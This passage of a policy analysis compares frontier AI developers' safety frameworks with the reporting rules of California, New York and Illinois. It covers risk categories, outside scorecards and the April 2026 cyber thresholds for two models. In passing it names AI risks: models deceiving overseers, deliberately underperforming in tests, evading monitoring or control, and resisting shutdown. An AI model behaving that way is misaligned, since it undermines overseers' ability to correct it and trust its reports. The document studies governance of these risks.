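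Anthropic says the scaling policy sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Legal liability is probably another reason for keeping the two documents separate. The Attorney General can sue if Anthropic breaks a commitment in the Compliance Framework, but breaking one that appears only in the scaling policy probably does not violate SB 53. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore drop a voluntary commitment openly, but it would take a legal risk if it claimed to be keeping one it had dropped.

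The Attorney General could argue that the scaling policy is enforceable too. The act defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the scaling policy seems to fit. Anthropic would presumably answer that it has named a different document as its framework under the act.

Keeping the scaling policy separate from the Compliance Framework may well encourage a company to be more ambitious, since lawyers would remove the aspirations if every one could lead to a penalty. But Anthropic also argues that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improve or competition grows. The separation weakens this effect, because a company probably doesn't have to publish a justification for a change that affects only the scaling policy, as it must for a material change to the Compliance Framework.

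It is hard to decide which of Anthropic's documents to use when comparing companies. If a competitor has a single framework for both purposes, comparing it with Anthropic's Compliance Framework could make Anthropic look less ambitious than it is. Using the scaling policy instead would credit Anthropic with promises that California may not be able to enforce. A careful regulator would need both documents and a list of their differences.

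### Lining up the reports

If a regulator put one transparency report each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a table with five rows, SB 53 would guarantee only some of the entries.

| Row | What a large developer must include | What can still differ | Can a reader compare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories assessed | A summary of the catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework | How the developer divides up and defines the risks | Partly |
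| Verdict | A summary of the results | The threshold, and the wording of the result | Not without the thresholds |
| Tests named | Nothing specific | Whether the report names any tests, and under what conditions the developer ran them | Only where developers used the same test in the same way |
| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Who they were, what access they had, and whether the report gives their findings | Yes for whether outsiders took part, rarely for what they found |
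| Redactions | Their nature and justification, as far as secrecy allows | How much is missing, and how fully the developer explains it | Partly |

The row for categories is the easiest to begin with because all three companies work from the same legal definition. Anthropic says its Compliance Framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. This is close to California's list, but the company's summary does not mention theft or extortion by a model acting alone. Anthropic might include those crimes under loss of control or cyber offence, or might regard them as too unlikely to cause a billion-dollar loss. Another company could put them in their own category. The regulator would have to read the definitions before deciding whether a missing category means that a company did not assess the risk.

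The row for verdicts looks the most useful and is probably the most misleading. Consider an invented summary that seems to meet the wording of the act:

*We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It remained below our thresholds in all three areas. An outside firm took part in the cyber assessment. We reviewed these results before release.*

If all three companies published these same four sentences, their rows would match, but the regulator could not tell which model was most capable. The summary includes no test names or scores, and "our thresholds" would mean something different for each company. A court might find such a report insufficiently detailed, but the act does not specify what else it should contain.

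Actual system cards can contain much more than this. The extra detail helps most when two companies name the same test and state how many attempts they allowed and what tools the model had, because the regulator can then fill in one row of its own comparison table. But this detail is voluntary, so a company can leave out a test on which its new model did badly, as long as the omission does not make its statements about risk misleading.

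Regulators can use the row for outside evaluators to see which companies used any, because a company that used none must in effect admit it. The row does not show how thorough the evaluators were, since a two-day trial through the public website and a two-month study with the safeguards switched off could both appear as "one outside firm took part".

Redactions are hard to compare because the regulator doesn't know what they cover. One company may black out ten paragraphs of harmless technical detail while another removes a single number, the success rate on the most important test. A company can also write a short summary that needs no redactions and so appear more open than a competitor that published a long, partly redacted report.

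### New York's power to make rules

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it placed broad duties on developers without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law.

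California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" them. The words "in detail" could give New York a stronger case against a company that answers in generalities.

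A bigger difference is that New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference page for the insurance industry, describes this as authority to adopt rules and regulations as needed to implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's authority broad. The office might be able to define "in detail" by requiring each developer to state its thresholds, the number of attempts in each test and the date of the model version it tested. A developer could object that this goes beyond implementing the act, since the legislature chose to leave those matters open. But New York, unlike California, has a plausible legal route to a common format.

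The New York office also has more control over internal-use summaries. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement, so the office could insist on the same dates for every developer. It can also share the summaries with other government bodies, such as a federal testing centre, whose staff could compare them with their own results.

### Illinois's audits

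Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same core template as the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

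Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the third party audits whether the developer has complied with the law. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and set out the audit's method. It also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

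Such an audit would make each report more trustworthy but no easier to compare with others. If one firm's biological threshold is a model that can help a graduate and another's is a model that can help an expert, honest auditors could find that both firms followed their frameworks perfectly. A regulator would have useful confirmation that the firms had run the tests they described, but the firms' verdicts would still be based on different thresholds.

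Under the engrossed bill, auditors would see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published. An audit firm that worked for several developers would know which one had the weakest tests or the loosest thresholds. But the bill would let developers restrict note-taking and copying and require confidentiality, so the firm probably could not publish a comparison. The state would receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

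The engrossed bill also required developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A researcher could then collect every developer's summaries automatically, but would still not know whether "moderate" in one file meant the same thing as "below threshold" in another, because the bill set no common fields or scales. The bill did let the state's emergency management agency prescribe the form of a separate yearly disclosure statement, but the items it listed for that statement were company names, addresses, owners and contact people.

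Enforcement is somewhat stronger than in California. Latham & Watkins report a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much will depend on whether there are enough capable auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers in California and elsewhere also want mandatory audits, and are still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are.

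### The case for flexibility

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that, because AI changes so fast, lawmakers who write a rule too early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they design their own procedures and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check their claims.

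The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the early choices California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. It predicts that these choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined OES, which receives the confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.

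*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view of the three state laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic wants any federal law to set light minimum standards that can change as companies agree on better practices.

This argument is fairly strong for thresholds and safeguards. If California had fixed a list of tests in September 2025, developers might now be reporting near-perfect scores on several of them, and the list would no longer distinguish the leading models. The argument is much weaker against common reporting rules. A rule requiring developers to state how many attempts a model had at each task would not lock in any test and would still make sense after the tests changed.

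### The critics' case

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the law as a first step but finds that it includes no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

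This conflicts with the Carnegie report, which describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of the act supports the critics more. OES reviews incident reports and receives summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, but the act doesn't expressly give either the power to test models or routinely inspect developers' records. Whistleblowers may matter more. The act protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. Such employees could tell the Attorney General if they knew that a reassuring verdict rested on a test the company never ran, but they would usually have no violation to report if they only thought the company's threshold was too high.

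Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill, and the Assembly committee's list of changes supports this. Several of the changes removed sources of information that regulators could have used to compare developers, including independent audits starting in 2030 and fuller reports from smaller developers. Supporters can reply that Newsom might have vetoed a tougher bill, as he did Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, which would have left California with no mandatory reports to compare.

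LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. If two companies each report that a model deceived its overseers, one might have saved every step the model took while the other kept only a summary. Investigators could work out how serious the first incident was, but they would have to rely on the second company's own account of its incident.

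## The risk categories developers choose, and attempts to score their frameworks

A developer's risk taxonomy is the list of risks in its safety framework, with their definitions. It affects what the company reports later, because a company has little reason to set thresholds or publish tests for a danger it doesn't track.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It found that nine of them cover two to four risk areas, mostly drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Most companies don't explain why they chose some of these areas and left out others.

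### Seven companies side by side

The table below sorts seven companies' risk categories under the EU code's four specified risks, and each column heading gives the nearest match in SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have two rows each because they now have one framework for their own purposes and another for the law.

The first five rows follow Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The other four follow METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), so they may miss later changes. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

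| Company and document | CBRN (SB 53: expert-level help with such a weapon) | Cyber offence (SB 53: only attacks without meaningful human oversight) | Loss of control (SB 53: evading control; perhaps also serious crimes a model commits alone) | Harmful manipulation (SB 53: no match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | Partial: chemical and biological only | Tested, but no threshold | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research | None |
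| Anthropic, compliance framework, December 2025 | Tiers | Tiers | Tiers for sabotage and loss of control | Not in the company's summary |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Partial: biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study, no threshold | Threshold | Partial: AI self-improvement; four related abilities under study, no threshold | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Partial: upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats | Tiers | Tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Tracked, but no tiers |
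| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Thresholds for AI research, and a lower one for stealth | Threshold, "exploratory" |
| Meta | Partial: chemical and biological | Threshold | None | None |
| xAI | Tracked under "malicious use" | Tracked under "malicious use" | Tracked | None |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold for "advanced autonomy", including AI research | None |
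| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Partial: automated AI research | None |

All seven companies track biological weapons and at least test for cyberattacks. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyber tiers, but its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, so a regulator who read only the policy would miss the tiers.

Several CBRN entries are narrower than the heading suggests. OpenAI explains that much of the information needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so it cannot fully study that risk outside a classified setting. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four kinds of weapon until 2026, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

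The categories match least closely in the column for loss of control. Amazon tracks whether a model can automate AI research, which could produce new models faster than people can check them. A threshold for automated research is related to the EU's category but doesn't cover it, because a company could automate its research and still be able to switch everything off, and a model that deceives its developer might be a poor researcher.

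A company can match a law's categories more closely in its definitions than in its thresholds, as OpenAI's legal framework shows. Its definition of loss of control includes SB 53's list of crimes by a model acting alone, such as extortion and theft. But the tiers for that category describe how well a model handles long projects and how well it deceives people or evades monitoring. None of them mentions extortion or theft. A model capable of extorting money from companies could still be in the lowest tier if it could not yet do an expert's work on complex projects.

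Companies also set different minimum levels of harm. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's legal framework includes SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that caused $2 billion in damage would be a systemic risk under OpenAI's framework, but would probably be too small to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

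### How grouping changes the count

The number of risk categories in a framework depends heavily on how a company, or an outsider, groups them, so a longer list is not necessarily more thorough.

Meta and xAI each had two categories in METR's survey, but only xAI's covered loss of control. Meta's were cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI's were loss of control and malicious use, which includes both cyber and CBRN weapons. xAI could raise its count to three by splitting "malicious use" in two, without testing for anything new.

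Counts of the risks in Google's framework vary even more. In December 2025, METR listed five for version 3.0: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google combines the last two and refers to four domains. It also sorts these into two kinds of risk, misuse and everything else. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts the assessment of AI research under the heading "Loss of Control".

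Google did not drop a risk when the count fell from five to four, but it did make a change that the count doesn't show. Version 3.0 had "critical" capability levels for misalignment. In version 3.1, the level that concerns a model's ability to get round oversight is only a "tracked" one, a new and lower kind of level. If a model reaches a critical level, Google adds a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) to its risk assessment, but it does not promise one for a tracked level.

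Splitting can also make a single finding look more or less serious. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon but is otherwise harmless. It would reach a threshold in one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, but only one of Anthropic's four thresholds, because Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. If each company had such a model, a summary might list one as reaching "a third of thresholds" and the other "a quarter", even though they were equally dangerous.

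How developers group risks seems to have affected at least one published score. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 63% for how well it classifies known risks, the highest mark of any company, and credited it with splitting autonomy into four subcategories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. But OpenAI calls these research categories, meaning they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and it was still developing threat models and tests for them. Google scored 43% on the same criterion, although Stelling and colleagues found it was the only company to cover all four areas they looked for.

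Finer categories still have some value. A company that lists deliberate underperformance separately shows that it knows about the problem, and outsiders can ask what the company is doing about it. But a regulator comparing coverage should probably ignore the number of headings and ask which dangerous abilities each company has tested.

### Harmful manipulation

Regulators and developers disagree about manipulation more than about any other risk in the table. The EU code covers it, but the American state laws do not.

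SB 53's definition would exclude some very serious cases. If a foreign government used a model to swing a national election, the damage to the country could be enormous without any deaths or loss of property. Even if AI-written propaganda set off a riot that killed 60 people, the incident would probably not count, because spreading propaganda isn't one of the model behaviors the definition covers.

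OpenAI has changed its approach to this risk twice. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through its published rules for how models should behave, its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

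Manipulation returned to OpenAI's risk categories in May 2026, when the company published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the EU code and SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. For the other three EU risks, it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three tiers, but it does neither for manipulation and describes its approach there as exploratory.

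The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's document is only the public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation. But the company says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, so any tiers are probably rough.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before release. The argument has some merit because an influence campaign's success depends on factors that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as the number of fake accounts, the audience and the news that week. Monitoring can also catch campaigns that use methods no tester thought of.

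However, monitoring starts only after a model is available, and a developer can monitor only the use that passes through its own systems. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the company can't see what they do with it. So OpenAI's argument doesn't apply to every developer, and a regulator that accepted it from OpenAI might still want tests from a company that releases weights.

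Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations involving human participants. A model now reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls its work on this risk exploratory and says the threshold may change substantially.

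In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google gives about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about 12 for CBRN and 7 for cyber. The manipulation chapter covers threat models, an assessment against the threshold, elicitation and outside testing. But the report's later chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyber and CBRN and none on manipulation. Google reports at length on how persuasive its model is, while OpenAI relies mainly on measures to stop people from misusing its models.

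These two kinds of evidence are very hard to compare. Suppose Google found that 12% of people changed their minds on some question after talking to its model, compared with 8% after reading a leaflet, and OpenAI reported that it had shut down 30 influence operations in six months. (All these figures are invented.) OpenAI's 30 cases might mean that its model is very persuasive, that it has many users, or that its investigators are good. Google's result would not help a regulator decide between these explanations.

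Anthropic does not name manipulation in the thresholds of its scaling policy or in the summary of its compliance framework. It says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns that the scaling policy does not cover. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, only Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion. Signatories must assess the risk of manipulation regardless of what they publish, so the AI Office should know more about their assessments than outsiders do.

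OpenAI defines all four of the EU's specified risks, but its public document has tiers for only three, so it covers all four only if coverage doesn't require tiers. Google covers all four either way, if an exploratory threshold is enough.

### Why developers say their lists differ

Developers can reasonably say they sell different products to different people. NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considers research on the likelihood of these dangers too immature.

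Google says that a small private release may pose far less risk than a large public one, and it takes this into account when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It also regards a release as less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.

Meta builds a similar comparison into its thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Arguably, a Meta model could fall below the threshold because a competitor had already released something equally dangerous. This makes sense as a measure of the harm Meta would add, but Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure their risk against one another could weaken their standards together.

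Companies also have different ideas about how a disaster would happen. Meta describes particular scenarios, such as an attack, automated from start to finish, that breaks into a well-protected corporate network. Others start from an ability that could be dangerous in many ways, as Amazon does with automated AI research. Starting with scenarios probably produces narrower categories, because the company lists only dangers for which it can describe a path to disaster.

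Anthropic's reason for the short list in its scaling policy is more practical. It wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

These reasons justify a good deal of variety, but companies don't apply them very openly. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria for including a risk, requiring it to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. But neither company explains which criteria the risks it leaves out fail to meet.

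The requirement that a risk be measurable is somewhat questionable, because a company may leave out a danger only because nobody knows how to test for it. A regulator shouldn't take that omission as evidence that the danger is small. An unexplained omission could also mean that the company studied the risk and found it remote, or that nobody at the company looked.

### Two surveys of the same twelve companies

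Outsiders have tried to compare frameworks more systematically. METR's survey is the simplest to interpret because it doesn't score the frameworks. METR chose nine elements that a framework might contain, noted which companies' documents contained each one, and quoted the relevant passages. It put the matching text from the EU code and SB 53 next to these passages, so a reader can see what a company had already promised voluntarily.

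All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. Eleven had security measures for model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and nine said when or how often they would test. Eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full ability in tests, which is worrying for anyone comparing the companies' test scores.

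It can be hard to tell even whether a framework has capability thresholds. METR counts xAI among the nine companies that have them, because xAI describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. They add that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored above the draft's cyber thresholds. Both accounts could be accurate, since the final version could have quantitative thresholds without the specific ones in the draft.

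Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how well each framework covers a topic. They took 65 criteria from a proposed method for managing AI risk, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

- risk identification, such as looking for unknown dangers and working out how harm could happen
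- risk analysis and evaluation, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match
- risk treatment, such as safeguards, security and monitoring
- risk governance, such as who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company publishes.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It scored 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 25% if it addressed it partly with few details, and 75% if it covered it in substantial detail with minor gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the results. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, which covered twelve companies on 65 criteria.

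The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the criteria describe an ideal that borrows from industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of the ideal.

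The table below combines the two surveys for the same seven companies. The second column shows how many of the nine elements METR found.

| Company | METR's elements | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
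| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

Five of these companies have all nine of METR's elements, but their overall scores range from 18% to 34%. A checklist can show that a company has written something about halting development, but not whether it has made a firm promise or only mentioned the possibility.

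The finer scores depend on which groups a regulator counts. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance. If a regulator counted only the other three groups and weighted them equally, OpenAI would come first with about 33%, Anthropic second with about 29%, and Meta and Google would tie at about 23%. Both orderings are defensible, so a one-point gap means little.

Other scorecards rank the companies quite differently. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, also put Google ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, while those projects also considered other evidence, such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while the wording of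 Google's left the company more discretion.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then scored it. The framework came third of the twelve, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check the result. But people who help write a framework tend to include the things they consider important, which could have raised G42's score.

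### Why a high score is not a low risk

Stelling and colleagues say they measured whether frameworks describe the right processes, not whether those processes are any good. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it then hires an auditor who knows little about AI.

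A company may also break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Another company may have excellent internal practices but write very little about them. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method would underrate such a company, but they think companies should publish these practices.

Above all, a framework score includes no information about the model. Cohere's score is less than a quarter of Anthropic's, but Anthropic trains far more capable models, and a weak framework matters much less if a model can't do anything very dangerous. Suppose Firm A's framework scores 60% and its model could help thousands of people carry out cyberattacks, while Firm B's framework scores 10% and its model can barely write working code. Firm B almost certainly poses less risk, even though its framework is worse.

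The scores are more useful for finding weaknesses that companies share than for ranking them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because companies tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. No company scored above 10% for looking for entirely new kinds of danger. A regulator could use these findings to decide what to ask every company about.

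### How quickly the scores go out of date

In principle, scores could also show whether a company's commitments are getting stronger or weaker. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed for this purpose. But comparing their scores with SaferAI's 2024 ratings would be misleading, because those ratings also drew on system cards and research papers. A company's score could have fallen simply because SaferAI stopped counting some of its documents.

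Frameworks also change faster than anyone scores them. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2, published in May 2025 and since replaced. METR's survey also used version 2.2, so it lists cyber operations and all of CBRN among the threats that Anthropic's policy covers. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were still citing METR's December counts.

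It is hard to guess how the new policy would score. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmaps as public goals rather than hard commitments. Both changes would probably lower its score under a method that rewards firm promises. But Anthropic has promised detailed reports on the overall risk from its models and aims to have independent outsiders review them, which could partly offset the loss.

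## Cyberattack thresholds: GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Both models could carry out a long simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. The simulation was built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Regulators therefore had a shared test, which developers' own submissions rarely provide. Regulators still couldn't be sure which model was more capable, and the two companies treated the models very differently under their safety frameworks.

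### What each company counts as dangerous

Most of the wording below comes from Anterola and colleagues. The last row follows a description in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Company and document | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by carrying out a whole attack on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations |
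| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "Critical" | The model, with tools, finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
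| Anthropic, scaling policy before version 3.0 | A description of a worrying ability (to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks"), with the exact threshold and safeguards still undecided |
| Anthropic, scaling policy from version 3.0 | None |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Risk tiers for cyber offence that take account of novelty, persistence and the extent of automation |

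Testers can at least design tasks for the abilities OpenAI lists. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much harm a model would add, which can't be determined from test scores alone. The company would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, then decide what counts as "sufficient" and "severe".

Outsiders disagree about what kind of threshold Google has. Anterola and colleagues classify it as an outcome threshold, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists it as a capability threshold. The wording supports either reading, but the difference matters to a regulator. A strong test result could be enough to cross a capability threshold, whereas with an outcome threshold Google could accept the same result and argue that the model would add little harm in practice.

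The baselines differ too. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google compares a model's help with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI specifies no baseline for either of its cyber thresholds. If criminals can already download a free model that does most of what a new one can do, the new model helps them a great deal compared with having no generative AI but adds little to what the free model offers.

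Companies agree more on the general dangers. The Frontier Model Forum found that their cyber thresholds mostly describe one of two dangers: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. But it accepts that words such as "significant" leave each company to use its own judgement, which may make comparisons unreliable.

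A numerical threshold would help regulators compare submissions. Jackson and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Another company could have run a similar experiment on its own model, although the result would still have depended on which people and tasks it chose.

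### Did Anthropic have a cyber threshold?

Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview. This is true of version 3.0 of the company's voluntary scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Summaries of such policies go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum had listed the old description as Anthropic's cyber threshold only eleven days before version 3.0 took effect.

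The claim is too strong if applied to Anthropic as a whole. In December 2025, the company published a separate compliance framework that includes a tiered system for judging cyber capabilities. Jackson and colleagues confirm that the framework has these tiers but note that it doesn't explicitly link them to thresholds.

A tier works as a threshold, whatever its name, if Anthropic must add safeguards when a model reaches it. If the tier only labels the level of risk, Anterola and colleagues are closer to the truth. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview under both documents, so a regulator could ask which cyber tier the company assigned to the model and what that tier required.

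### How the two companies released their models

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk. It added safeguards, launched a programme called Trusted Access and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues think the threshold worked as intended, because OpenAI had described the trigger in advance and acted when the model met it.

Anthropic restricted its model more tightly. It explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it decided against general release largely because of the model's cyber abilities. It gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's cyber chapter, adds that Anthropic used automated classifiers to monitor for misuse.

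So the company without a cyber threshold in its voluntary policy imposed the stricter limits on access. Anterola and colleagues emphasise that no procedure in the scaling policy was triggered, and Anthropic states that the policy did not require the limits. A reader who looked only for crossed thresholds would misjudge how cautious each company had been.

Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold still matters for the next model. OpenAI has said in advance what level of ability will lead it to add safeguards. Anthropic made a decision about one model, and its scaling policy would have allowed it to decide differently about another with the same abilities.

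Mythos Preview would probably have met OpenAI's definition of High, as Anterola and colleagues argue. Its success in AISI's simulation is fairly weak evidence for this, because the simulated network had no active defenders and OpenAI's wording refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. But Anthropic also reports that the model could autonomously find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, which fits the other half of OpenAI's definition, on automated discovery and exploitation. It is harder to judge whether the model came close to Critical, because that depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected the systems it exploited were.

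### Why Mythos Preview has two scores

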